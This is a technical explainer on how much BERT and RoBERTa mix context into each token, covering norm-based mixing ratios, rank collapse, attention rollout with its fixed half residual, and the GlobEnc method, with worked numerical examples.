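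Kobayashi and colleagues use the result to suggest why summing BERT's token vectors represents a sentence poorly. Older methods assign each word one fixed vector whose length reflects the word's importance, so important words dominate a sum. BERT's layer normalization makes its token vectors nearly equal in length. On this account, a word's importance affects how much context its vector takes in, which a simple sum doesn't take into account. They did not run experiments to test this explanation.

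### Why the output of attention is short

If attention returned a vector as long as x_i, and all of it came from other tokens, adding x_i would give a mixing ratio of 50%. The measured 22.3% in BERT-base requires a much shorter attention output. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to the heads' value and output matrices, which shrink the vectors that pass through them, and to the heads giving high weights to vectors that are already short.

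To estimate the first effect, they treat all heads in a layer as if they assigned the same attention weights. The heads' transformations then combine into a single one:

f(x) = Σ_h f^h(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

W_V and W_O hold the value and output matrices of all heads side by side. The question is how much f changes the length of a typical vector.

Ignoring the bias, we write M for the product of the two matrices. Like any such matrix, M rotates a vector, stretches or shrinks it along d perpendicular directions by factors σ_1, …, σ_d, and rotates it again. (A rotation here may include a reflection.) This is the singular value decomposition of M, and the factors are its singular values.

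Now let x be a random vector whose d coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so the expected squared length of x is d. The first rotation doesn't change the distribution. The stretching multiplies the k-th squared coordinate by σ_k², and the second rotation leaves the length alone. The expected squared length after the transformation is therefore σ_1² + … + σ_d², which gives

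‖f(x)‖ / ‖x‖ ≈ √((σ_1² + … + σ_d²) / d)

If a matrix has three singular values, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, their squares add up to 2.24, and the estimated expansion is √(2.24 / 3), or about 0.86. To include the bias, Kobayashi and colleagues append a 1 to every vector and take the singular values of the correspondingly larger matrix.

The mean over layers is 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large, so the matrices shrink a random vector in these models, but this effect alone is far too small to explain the mixing ratio. If attention only multiplied the length by 0.88, the ratio would be 0.88 / 1.88, or 47%.

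The next table applies this calculation to all eight models. The measured ratios include the residual connection but not layer normalization. The last column shows the factor by which the context still has to shrink to reach the measured ratio. For BERT-base, a ratio of 22.3% means the context is 0.287 times as long as the token's own part, so the factor is 0.287 / 0.88 = 0.33. These factors are rough because they come from averages and count the whole attention output as context.

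| Model | Estimated expansion | Ratio from expansion alone | Measured ratio | Further shrinkage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.80 | 44% | 19.1% | × 0.30 |
| BERT-base | 0.88 | 47% | 22.3% | × 0.33 |
| BERT-medium | 0.87 | 47% | 20.9% | × 0.30 |
| BERT-small | 1.31 | 57% | 29.6% | × 0.32 |
| BERT-mini | 1.24 | 55% | 27.2% | × 0.30 |
| BERT-tiny | 1.86 | 65% | 37.8% | × 0.33 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.94 | 48% | 19.8% | × 0.26 |
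| RoBERTa-base | 1.30 | 57% | 19.6% | × 0.19 |

The remaining factor is nearly constant across the six sizes of BERT, at 0.30 to 0.33. The matrices therefore account quite well for the differences between these models, including the high ratio of BERT-tiny. They do not explain why the ratios are low in all six, because something else shortens the context to about a third in each.

RoBERTa-base fits the explanation worst. Its matrices lengthen a random vector by between 10% and 49% in every layer, but its mixing ratio is lower than BERT-base's. BERT-small and RoBERTa-base have almost the same estimated expansion, but their ratios differ by 10 percentage points. A model can therefore have a low mixing ratio without matrices that shrink vectors.

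High weights on short vectors could explain part of the missing factor. Kobayashi and colleagues' 2020 paper found this pattern in BERT-base for [SEP] and, more weakly, for [CLS], commas and full stops. These tokens made up about 11% of the vectors in its sample but receive much of the attention weight. If half of a head's weight falls on vectors of negligible length, the output is about half as long as it would otherwise be, which is a large reduction but not as large as a factor of 0.3.

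Averaging can also shorten the output. Each head computes a weighted average of its transformed vectors, and when vectors point in different directions, their weighted average is shorter than the weighted average of their lengths. For example, the equally weighted average of ten perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.32. Ferrando and colleagues report that the transformed vectors in BERT's early layers are well spread out, so some shortening is likely. The amount in each model is unknown, and the estimate from singular values leaves it out because that estimate considers one vector at a time.

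The estimate also assumes that all heads share one set of attention weights and that token vectors are random, and neither is true of a trained model. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that BERT's vectors for the tokens of one text are close together, which lets them compare the length of x_i with that of another token's transformed vector. But this also means that the average stretch over all directions may not apply to these vectors. In the example with three singular values, a vector along the third direction would shrink to 0.4 of its length, not to 0.86. Measuring the lengths of x_i, the transformed vectors and their weighted sum on real text would show how much each effect contributes.

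### How much layer normalization adds

Layer normalization lowers the average ratio in all eight models, but by very different amounts. The drop is 4.2 percentage points in BERT-large, 3.5 in BERT-base and 3.4 in RoBERTa-base. It is only 0.5 in BERT-tiny and 0.1 in RoBERTa-large, where the ratio goes from 19.8% to 19.7%.

Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the learned scaling vector γ shrinks what comes from attention, which gives the residual connection more relative weight. Subtracting the mean could also contribute, and their comparison of ratios with and without normalization doesn't separate its effect from that of γ. The result for RoBERTa-large shows that a trained model can have a low ratio without any such effect from normalization.

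*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) later examined the feed-forward network and the residual connection and normalization that follow it. A few coordinates of the feed-forward output have unusually large values, and γ in the normalization tends to be small in those coordinates, which shrinks them. In the BERT layers where the feed-forward network matters most, the correlation between γ and the size of the output in each coordinate ranged from −0.45 to −0.78.

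To see how much these coordinates matter, the researchers compared the contributions of all token pairs before and after the feed-forward network. They measured the change as one minus the rank correlation. The change averaged 0.21 over the layers of BERT-base, but fell to 0.09 when they ignored the 1% of coordinates with the smallest γ, about eight out of 768. The scaling of a few coordinates can therefore considerably affect a measure based on vector length.

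The residual connection around the feed-forward network, like the one around attention, carries a vector that is long compared with the update added to it. In most layers of BERT-base and GPT-2, this vector is more than twice as long as the feed-forward network's output. The difference is smaller in layers 10 and 11 of BERT, where the feed-forward network has a larger effect on the contributions.

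The drop from 22.3% to 18.8% may be partly temporary. Modarressi and colleagues found that the outlier weights in a BERT layer's two normalizations tend to oppose each other, so the second may restore some of what the first removes. The residual connection causes a much larger drop, which doesn't depend on γ and appears in every model that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in 2021.

### Attention without residual connections

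*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) gives a mathematical reason why a model would need to preserve so much of each token. It proves that, under certain limits on the weights and inputs, a stack of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward networks makes all token vectors converge to the same vector.

A matrix with identical rows has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of a single vector, so researchers call this convergence rank collapse. After a complete collapse, all positions have the same representation, and no later attention layer can make them differ again.

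Attention tends towards this state because it averages. If every token gave equal weight to all tokens, a single layer would give them all the same vector. Real heads give different tokens different weights, which slows the process. But the weights depend on differences between the token vectors, which also shrink.

Dong and colleagues split the matrix of token vectors into a part that is the same for every token and a remainder R that contains the differences. Adding the same amount to all of a token's scores doesn't change its attention weights after the softmax. Once such terms are removed, only a product that contains R twice can make one token's weights differ from another's. When R is small, the differences between tokens' weights are therefore of the order of R squared. The weights then multiply R, so the differences in the output are of the order of R cubed.

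For one layer with a single head, the result is

size of R after the layer ≤ (4β / √d_qk) × (size of R before the layer)³

where d_qk is the number of coordinates in a query or key, and β is a bound on the size of the learned matrices. (The measure of size combines the largest row sum and the largest column sum of the absolute values in R.) With H heads, the factor in brackets is H times as large.

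If that factor is 1 and R has a size of 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two, and less than 0.00000001 after three. Dong and colleagues call this doubly exponential convergence, because the exponent grows exponentially with the number of layers. The theorem guarantees collapse only if the learned matrices and the initial differences are small enough, but Dong and colleagues saw it over a much wider range in experiments.

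A residual connection changes the result because information no longer has to pass through attention in every layer. Dong and colleagues describe a network as a sum of paths, each of which uses one head or the residual connection at each layer. Without residual connections, every path through a 12-layer network contains 12 attention steps. Residual connections add shorter paths. If each layer has 12 heads, one path has no attention steps and copies the input, 144 paths have one step, and 9,504 have two. These short paths preserve differences between tokens that the long ones remove.

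The proof for networks with residual connections is weaker than the proof of collapse. It shows that with infinitely many settings of the weights, the differences do not shrink, however deep the network. In one simple example, all value matrices are zero, so attention adds nothing. Dong and colleagues do not determine how much of the differences a realistic network must retain.

Dong and colleagues also tested BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the residual connections, the token vectors quickly became alike in all three models, before and after training. The feed-forward networks did not seem to prevent this, although in theory they can slow it down. Dong and colleagues caution that removing residual connections from a trained model gives its feed-forward networks inputs very unlike those they received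 in training. They expect the vectors to become alike more slowly in a model retrained without residual connections.

One argument is that layer normalization doesn't prevent rank collapse, because rescaling a matrix cannot raise its rank. On this view, the residual connection is the crucial component, as it is in the measurements of BERT and RoBERTa.

In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer to move two points along two arcs of a circle, then applied the layer repeatedly to its own output. Without a residual connection or a feed-forward network, the points drifted together. A residual connection kept them apart, but because it preserves the input, it also tended to keep them from moving.

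Dong and colleagues tested how many attention steps a model uses by training small transformers with residual connections to memorize labels, sort letters, and find the outer boundary of a set of points. They then computed predictions using only the paths with a given number of attention steps. Paths with one step reached accuracies above 80%, 60% and 65% on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing. Paths with no attention steps contained no useful information about the task. The models therefore needed context, but could get much of it in one step.

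These results make the low mixing ratios less surprising. A deep network that replaced nearly all of each vector at every layer, as attention weights of 97% seem to imply, would risk losing the differences between its tokens. But the theory doesn't predict a particular ratio, such as BERT-base's average of 18.8%. The ratios in trained models probably also depend on the training task and the number of layers.

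### Newer encoders

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the 2021 measurements on ModernBERT (late 2024) or other recent encoders. The figures therefore describe BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) and can't be assumed to hold for their successors.

The main obstacle is that the position of layer normalization has changed. *NeoBERT* (2025) lists BERT and RoBERTa as post-norm models and ModernBERT as a pre-norm model. The NeoBERT model is also pre-norm and uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates without first subtracting their mean. In a pre-norm model, attention receives a normalized copy of the token's vector, while the residual connection carries the original, which can have a very different length.

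Some recent designs alter the residual connection too. *NeoMME* (2026) describes an encoder for text and other kinds of input that multiplies the output of each attention and feed-forward component by 1/√(2L) before adding it, where L is the number of layers. With 12 layers, that factor would be about 0.20. If attention returned a vector as long as the residual vector, the scaling alone would bring the mixing ratio down to 17%, but the learned matrices can offset this by producing longer vectors. The encoder also blends each token's initial input back into its current vector before attention, in learned proportions. A mixing ratio for this model would have to count that second copy of the input as part of the token's own contribution.

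## Combining layers to estimate mixing through the whole model

The mixing ratio describes one attention block. The vectors that enter a block already contain context from earlier blocks, so low ratios throughout a model do not measure how much of a token's final vector comes from other tokens. Estimating that requires combining the layers, and the standard method is rollout, which multiplies the layers' token-to-token matrices. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced rollout and a variant called attention flow.

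### How rollout works

Abnar and Zuidema treat the model as a graph. Each token has one node for its input vector and one for its vector after each layer. Edges connect every node to all the nodes one layer below. Each edge's weight is the attention weight averaged over the layer's heads, which they interpret as the proportion of information that passes along the edge.

A path leads from a node in the last layer down to an input token. Multiplying the weights along the path gives the proportion that travels by that route, and adding up all the paths between two nodes gives the input token's total contribution. Matrix multiplication does this for all tokens at once. If Â_l is the matrix for layer l, with a row for each receiving token and a column for each source, then

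R = Â_L Â_{L−1} … Â_1

Row i of R estimates how much each input token contributes to the final vector of token i. Each row of every factor sums to one, so each row of R does too.

With raw attention weights, this product would leave out the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema therefore start from a simplified layer, V_{l+1} = V_l + A V_l, where V_l holds the token vectors and A holds the attention weights. This equals (A + I) V_l, where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of A + I sum to two, so they divide by two:

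Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

The half in this fixed half residual comes from the division, and no measurement of a model supports it. The simplified layer has no value or output matrices, so attention returns a weighted average of the token vectors, and the layer gives that average the same weight as the token's own copied vector. In BERT-base, the real output of attention is much shorter than the vector it is added to. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* describes the assumption of equal weight as unjustified.

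### An example with three tokens

Suppose a two-layer model reads the tokens "old", "keys" and "rust", with these attention weights:

| Receiving token | Layer 1: old | Layer 1: keys | Layer 1: rust | Layer 2: old | Layer 2: keys | Layer 2: rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| keys | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| rust | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

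Halving the weights and adding 0.5 on the diagonal changes the layer 2 row for "rust" to (0.05, 0.40, 0.55). The layer 1 column for "old" becomes 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10. The contribution of "old" to the final vector of "rust" is therefore

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.255

In layer 2, "rust" gives "old" a weight of only 0.1. Most of the contribution from "old" comes through "keys", which took in a lot of "old" in layer 1. The same calculation gives contributions of 0.39 from "keys" and 0.355 from "rust" itself.

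The result depends heavily on the residual connection's share. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, uses a general version of the layer matrix, (1 − w)I + wA, where w is the share of attention. (Rola's own symbol for it is α.) Setting w to 0.5 gives ordinary rollout, and setting it to 1 leaves the residual connection out. For the final vector of "rust", the shares are:

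| Share of attention, w | old | keys | rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connection) | 72.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.5 (fixed half) | 25.5% | 39.0% | 35.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.7% | 23.0% | 69.3% |

"Old" contributes more than four times as much as "keys" without the residual connection, but less than "keys" with it. The residual connection cannot reorder the context tokens within one layer, but it can across layers, because it also determines how much indirect paths count. In a two-layer model, a path with two attention steps is scaled by w² and a path with one by w(1 − w). The two factors are equal at w = 0.5, but at w = 0.2 the first is a quarter of the second. Over 12 layers, paths have an average of 12w attention steps, which is 6 with ordinary rollout's fixed w = 0.5 and 2.4 with w = 0.2. If a model's residual connection supplies more than half, ordinary rollout overestimates the influence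 of tokens that contribute through long, indirect paths.

Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and a standard algorithm finds the largest total flow between two nodes. With the fixed half, up to 0.05 can flow from "rust" to "old" through the "old" node in the middle, 0.40 through "keys" and 0.10 through "rust", for a total of 0.55. The totals for "keys" and "rust" are 0.75 and 0.65. Scaled to sum to one, the three flows are 28%, 38% and 33%, a little more even than with rollout. Abnar and Zuidema also found flatter maps with attention flow. It is much slower than rollout on long texts because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square.

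### The original tests

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small encoder with six layers and eight heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model has to match the verb to "key" rather than "cabinets". It was right 96% of the time.

They estimated each token's importance with a method they call blank-out, replacing the tokens one at a time with an unknown-word token and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They also estimated importance from the gradients of the output with respect to each token's input vector. They then computed rank correlations between these importance scores and the scores for the [CLS] token, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

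| Score | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout agrees with blank-out much better than raw attention does. Rollout was designed for this problem, since a weight in layer 6 applies to a vector that already mixes many tokens and is therefore a poor measure of any single input token's contribution. But raw attention in layer 1, where each vector still represents one token, agrees with blank-out almost as well as the full rollout does (0.69 against 0.71). The experiment also set the residual connection's share only to one half, so it doesn't show whether that value is better than others.

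The results were much weaker on a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) fine-tuned on film reviews. Over 100 examples, the last-layer correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for attention flow and 0.09 for raw attention. On the verb task, rollout had reached a correlation of 0.54 with gradients. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

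Rollout also depends on attention weights that may not affect the model's output. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that when a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of attention weights generally produce the same output. In the simplest case, two tokens have identical transformed vectors, so moving attention from one to the other changes the rollout but not the model's output. Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, and Abnar and Zuidema suggest building their graph from what remains.

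### How small ratios add up

The measured mixing ratios allow a rough estimate without the fixed half. In BERT-base, the average ratio of 18.8% leaves 81.2% for the token's own part. If every block has this ratio and the two percentages are shares of the output, the path that stays at the token's own position in every block has a weight of 0.812¹², or about 8%, after 12 blocks. Its weight falls below 50% at the fourth block.

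The next table repeats the calculation for other models. The last column assumes that each block keeps exactly half.

| Model | Blocks | Mixing ratio per block | Weight of the path that never leaves the token | The same with the fixed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 37.3% | 39% | 25% |
| BERT-small | 4 | 27.2% | 28% | 6% |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 18.7% | 19% | 0.4% |
| BERT-base | 12 | 18.8% | 8% | 0.02% |
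| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 16.2% | 12% | 0.02% |
| BERT-large | 24 | 14.9% | 2% | 0.000006% |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 19.7% | 0.5% | 0.000006% |

BERT-tiny mixes in the most context per block but keeps the most weight on the direct path through the whole model, because it has only two blocks. Although BERT-large has the lowest mixing ratio per block, only about 2% of the weight stays on its direct path. For BERT-base, assuming a fixed mixing ratio of one half makes the direct path more than 300 times weaker than the measured ratio implies.

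These figures are only estimates, and they are more sensitive to some assumptions than to others. Ratios differ between layers, which lowers the share kept by the direct path for a given average ratio. If the blocks of a 12-layer model alternated between 5% and 32.6%, the average ratio would still be 18.8%, but the direct path would keep 7%. Differences between tokens can raise this share. If half the tokens had a ratio of 10% in every block and the other half 27.6%, the direct path would keep an average of 15% across tokens.

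Treating the lengths of the two parts as their shares is harder to justify, because the parts may point in different directions and later layers can stretch one more than the other. The calculation also ignores the feed-forward networks and the normalization after them. A feed-forward network is non-linear, so it does not simply pass on the parts of its input in the same proportions.

Finally, information can leave a token's position and return. In the example with the fixed half, "rust" contributes 0.355 to its own final vector. Of this, 0.33 (0.55 × 0.60) never left, and the other 0.025 moved to "old" or "keys" in layer 1 and returned in layer 2. A token's total share in its own final vector is therefore somewhat larger than the table suggests.

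Even so, the fact that a token mostly keeps its own identity in an average BERT-base block does not mean that it does so through the whole model. Under the same assumptions, about 23% of the weight in the final vector lies on paths that took in another token's vector exactly once, and 69% on paths that did so at least twice.

### Context carried by the residual connection

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects to the low mixing ratios because the residual connection dominates them, and they do not account for the context from previous layers already in the vector it carries. This omission could matter a lot. In the calculation above, the path that never left a token's position has a weight of only about 10% when the token enters the last block of BERT-base, yet the mixing ratio counts the whole incoming vector as the token's own part.

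A defender of the mixing ratio can reply that it measures what one block adds, so the incoming vector is the right baseline, wherever its content came from. If attention returns zero, the block adds no context, and the ratio is correctly zero. If earlier context in the residual vector also counted, this block could get a high score for copying what it received.

The vectors from other tokens are mixed too, and may contain information that originally came from the receiving token. The ratio counts that information as context. Neither side of the ratio therefore measures how much the original input tokens contributed.

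The reply supports the ratio as a measure of a single block, but not the broader claim that BERT preserves its tokens instead of mixing them. Kobayashi and colleagues mostly limit their conclusion to each attention block, and they take the results of Brunner and colleagues as a sign that mixing happens "little by little", which could still add up to a great deal of mixing by the end. Multiplying the layers' matrices also addresses the objection directly, because it traces the content of the residual vector back to the input tokens. The accuracy of the result then depends on how accurately each matrix represents the residual share.

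### Recovering a token from a mixed vector

Brunner and colleagues studied the same question by testing whether the token that started at a position can still be identified from the vector there, rather than by multiplying attention weights. They ran BERT-base on 408 examples, averaging 58 tokens each, from a collection of sentence pairs.

For each layer, they trained a linear map to predict a token's input vector from its hidden vector. They then checked whether the input vector closest to the prediction, among those in the same example, belonged to the right token. With cosine distance, this recovered 93% of the tokens from the last layer. Up to about layer 4, the lookup worked well even without a learned map because the hidden vectors stayed close enough to the input vectors.

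The form of the identity information changes with depth. A map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of the tokens from layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 recovered 94% there and did even better on most earlier layers. (An input vector also includes the token's position, which could help the lookup. Brunner and colleagues think position is not the only clue, because other researchers had found that BERT discards much of it after layer 3.)

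Their second method, Hidden Token Attribution, gives a very different impression. It uses the length of the gradient to measure how strongly a hidden vector responds to small changes in each input vector, then scales the results to sum to one. The median contribution of a token to its own vector was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the first three layers, each token was always the largest single contributor to the vector at its own position. This was no longer true for 18% of tokens by layer 6 and for 30% in the last two layers. Most of the context came from nearby tokens, although distant ones contributed more in later layers.

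Both results can be true because a token can be identified from its vector without contributing most of it. The lookup only has to choose among about 58 candidates. If a token contributes 10.7% of its own vector, the other 57 contribute an average of 1.6% each, so the right token contributes almost seven times as much as the average other token. A linear map can also amplify the directions that carry identity and suppress the rest. The lookup can succeed even when another token contributes more. In the last layer, 30% of tokens were not the largest contributors to their own vectors, but the lookup failed for only 7% of tokens, so it must have identified at least 23% of all tokens in spite of this.

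The low gradient figures are also partly due to how the method counts. It adds up a separate length for every input token, so many small effects produce a large total. For a token's own share to fall to 30.6% after one layer, the effect of each other token needs to average only 4% of the token's own effect. The mixing ratio in the average block, about 19%, looks so different because context vectors can cancel before their length is measured.

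After the last layer, Hidden Token Attribution estimates the original token's contribution at 10.7%, close to the 8% from the compounding calculation. The agreement may be a coincidence because the methods differ. Hidden Token Attribution uses gradients, which measure how sensitive a vector is to its inputs, including through changes in the attention weights, while the calculation multiplies average vector lengths. Both suggest that the original token accounts for a small part of the final vector, although most tokens remain easy to identify from it.

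### The fixed half in 2026

Researchers still use the fixed half five years after the first measurements that contradict it. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, applied it unchanged to a 12-layer vision transformer that classifies semiconductor wafer defects. They describe rollout as a comparatively direct readout of how the model routes information.

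When Jia and colleagues deleted the pixels that rollout ranked highest, the model's confidence dropped faster than in three other networks whose pixels they had ranked with a gradient-based method. The area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, was 0.211 for rollout and 0.432 to 0.525 for the others. But a method that hides random parts of the image and uses only the model's output scored about 0.1 on all four networks. The order of the networks also reversed when they blurred pixels instead of deleting them. A rollout map can be somewhat useful even if the residual connection's share is not really half, but this comparison does not show how much better the map would be with a measured share.

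In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer to bring its rollout map closer to human attention. They chose rollout because it includes the residual connections, but they represented these by adding an identity matrix and rescaling the rows, which again fixes the residual share at half. Training can then improve the map by changing attention weights that have little effect on the vectors.

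Some researchers add the identity matrix without rescaling. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) multiplied two matrices of the form I + A from a small forecasting model. The product is four times the ordinary rollout, with the same balance between attention and the residual connection. They found that its effective rank, roughly the number of independent patterns in it, rose with the complexity of the system the model was forecasting. Multiplying a matrix by four does not affect this rank, but changing the residual connection's share would, because the identity matrix has the highest possible rank. With a different share, the effective rank may well still rise with complexity, but perhaps at a different rate.

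A related method, GAE, first weights the attention maps by how strongly they affect the output. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) explains that GAE then performs rollout, which still treats residual connections as identity matrices and ignores the rest of the model.

The weight of one half predictably makes the rows of the rollout matrix almost identical in deep models. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured this in transformers that predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. They used the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most dissimilar rows. It is zero if all rows are the same and one if two rows have no overlap.

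| Layers | Measured coefficient | 0.5 to the power of the number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

At every depth tested, from 3 to 20 layers, the measured value is less than twice 0.5^L, where L is the number of layers. The formula would produce 0.5^L if all tokens in a layer had the same attention weights. Only the term 0.5I would then distinguish one row from another, so each layer would halve the differences between rows, regardless of what the model had learned. With a residual share of 81.2%, as in the average block of BERT-base, the coefficient after 20 layers would be about 0.016, some 16,000 times larger than with a share of 50%. Predictive accuracy hardly changed with depth in these models, even though the map collapsed.

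When the rows are nearly identical, a rollout map can still show which input tokens receive the most attention overall, but not which tokens use which others. Biccari and colleagues therefore rank variables by their column totals and present rollout only as a description of attention. Their ranking shared several of its top six variables with a gradient-based ranking, but the correlation across all 72 variables was close to zero.

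Rola found a similar collapse in DINOv2-L, a 24-layer vision model. Its average rollout had a coefficient of 0.0022, which would mean that all parts of an image have nearly the same representation. Yet the model's vectors can be used to outline objects and estimate depth at individual pixels, which would be impossible if they were interchangeable. Rola attributes the discrepancy to what rollout leaves out, including the value matrices, the feed-forward networks and normalization. It also attributes it to the fixed half, since DINOv2 scales its attention output by learned factors. The experiment does not separate these causes.

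A two-token case from the same paper shows the effect of weighting the residual connection at 0.5. If each token gives all its attention to the other, 0.5A + 0.5I assigns both tokens the row (0.5, 0.5), so the map loses every difference between them in a single layer. With a residual share of 81.2%, the rows would be (0.812, 0.188) and (0.188, 0.812), and the coefficient would be 0.62 instead of zero.

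## Adding the second layer normalization: GlobEnc

Rollout multiplies the layers' matrices, so each matrix should describe the whole step from the vectors that enter one layer to the vectors that enter the next. A matrix for the attention block alone covers only part of this step, because the block's output x̃_i still has to pass through the feed-forward network, a second residual connection and a second layer normalization before it reaches the next layer. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi et al., 2022) extends the decomposition to the end of the layer, except for the feed-forward network's own output, and uses the resulting matrices in rollout.

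### From the attention block to the whole layer

Let p_j = g_y(y_j) be the part of x̃_i that comes from token j. The rest of the layer computes LN(u), where u = FFN(x̃_i) + x̃_i. The second residual connection copies x̃_i, and with it every p_j. The distributive law for layer normalization then applies to the second normalization as it did to the first.

The feed-forward network is the obstacle because it applies a non-linear function to each of 3,072 numbers. One simple function of this kind keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. BERT uses a smoother version called GELU. If two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to one of the numbers, the simple function receives 1 and returns 1. Applied to the two contributions separately, it returns 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

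Modarressi and colleagues therefore drop the network's output and keep only what the residual connection carries:

e_j = ((p_j − m(p_j)) / s(u)) ⊙ γ₂

Here γ₂ is the learned scaling vector of the second normalization, and the length ‖e_j‖ is token j's contribution to token i in this layer. The vectors e_j no longer add up to the layer's real output, since FFN(x̃_i) is missing. The feed-forward network still affects the standard deviation s(u), but s(u) is a single number that scales all of token i's parts equally, so it cannot change the mixing ratio or the order of the contributions to token i.

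The second normalization can change both, through centring and γ₂. In the earlier four-dimensional example, the first normalization had γ = (1.5, 1, 1, 0.5) and lowered the mixing ratio from 21.4% to 14.5%. Suppose the second normalization reverses this scaling, with γ₂ = (0.67, 1, 1, 2). Before division by s(u), the token's own part then has length 2.33 and the summed context has length 0.66, so the ratio rises to 22.1%, close to the original 21.4%. If γ₂ were the same as γ, the ratio would instead fall from 14.5% to 10.0%.

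### Multiplying the matrices

For each layer l, the lengths ‖e_j‖ form a matrix N_l with one row per receiving token. GlobEnc multiplies these matrices as ordinary rollout does:

R = N_L N_{L−1} … N_1

The residual connections are already in the lengths, so there is no identity matrix to add.

The equations in *GlobEnc* do not scale the rows of N_l to sum to one before multiplying the matrices. They include that step only for a comparison version with a fixed half residual, and rows of attention weights sum to one anyway. Scaling the rows can change the result. Suppose the [CLS] vector in the upper of two layers receives a part of length 1 from each of two tokens, A and B. In the lower layer, A's vector has a part of length 3 from A and one of length 1 from B, while B's vector has parts of length 0.5 from A and 1.5 from B. Multiplying the lengths directly gives A a total of 3.5 and B 2.5,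 or 58% and 42%. If the rows are first scaled to sum to one, each token gets 50%.

There are reasons to scale the rows. If A's vector is longer, the part A adds in the upper layer is already longer, so multiplying that part by an unscaled row counts the length twice. In BERT, normalization limits this problem by giving the token vectors similar lengths. But the lengths of a vector's parts can add up to much more than the vector's own length, and the excess varies between tokens. Without row scaling, s(u) also matters again, because it determines how much weight an intermediate token's row has in the product.

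### The comparison with gradients

To test GlobEnc, Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on three classification tasks. For SST-2, the model predicts whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. For MNLI, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The third task, HateXplain, concerns hate speech. The classifier takes the final [CLS] vector as input, so they used the [CLS] row of R to estimate the importance of each input token.

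They compared these estimates with gradient-times-input saliency. If c is the model's score for the correct class and v_i is the input vector of token i,

saliency of token i = ‖(∂c/∂v_i) ⊙ v_i‖

The gradient ∂c/∂v_i shows how fast the score changes as each coordinate of the input vector changes. Multiplying each coordinate's gradient by its value keeps the product small where the input is almost zero, even if the gradient is steep. With a gradient of (0.5, −2) and an input of (4, 0.1), the products are 2 and −0.2, so the first coordinate dominates although its gradient is smaller in magnitude. The length of the vector of products, 2.01, is the token's saliency. Saliency has no sign, so a token that is evidence against the correct class can have as high a saliency as one that supports it.

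The table shows the rank correlation between saliency and each measure after rollout through all 12 layers, averaged over the validation examples.

| Measure used in rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights, fixed half residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
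| Norms, fixed half residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms, measured residual, first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Norms, measured residual, both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Neither plain weights nor plain norms include a residual connection, so comparing them isolates the effect of vector length. On SST-2, the correlation rises from −0.11 with plain weights to 0.44 with plain norms.

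For norms, a fixed half residual adds only 0.04 on SST-2, while the real residual vector adds 0.29. The real vector usually supplies more than half of the block's output, and its share varies between tokens and layers. The experiment does not separate the effect of the larger share from the effect of its variation. Fixing the share everywhere near the measured average of about 80% would show how much the variation matters. Part of the gain could also come from scaling, because the rows are scaled with the fixed half residual but not with the measured one.

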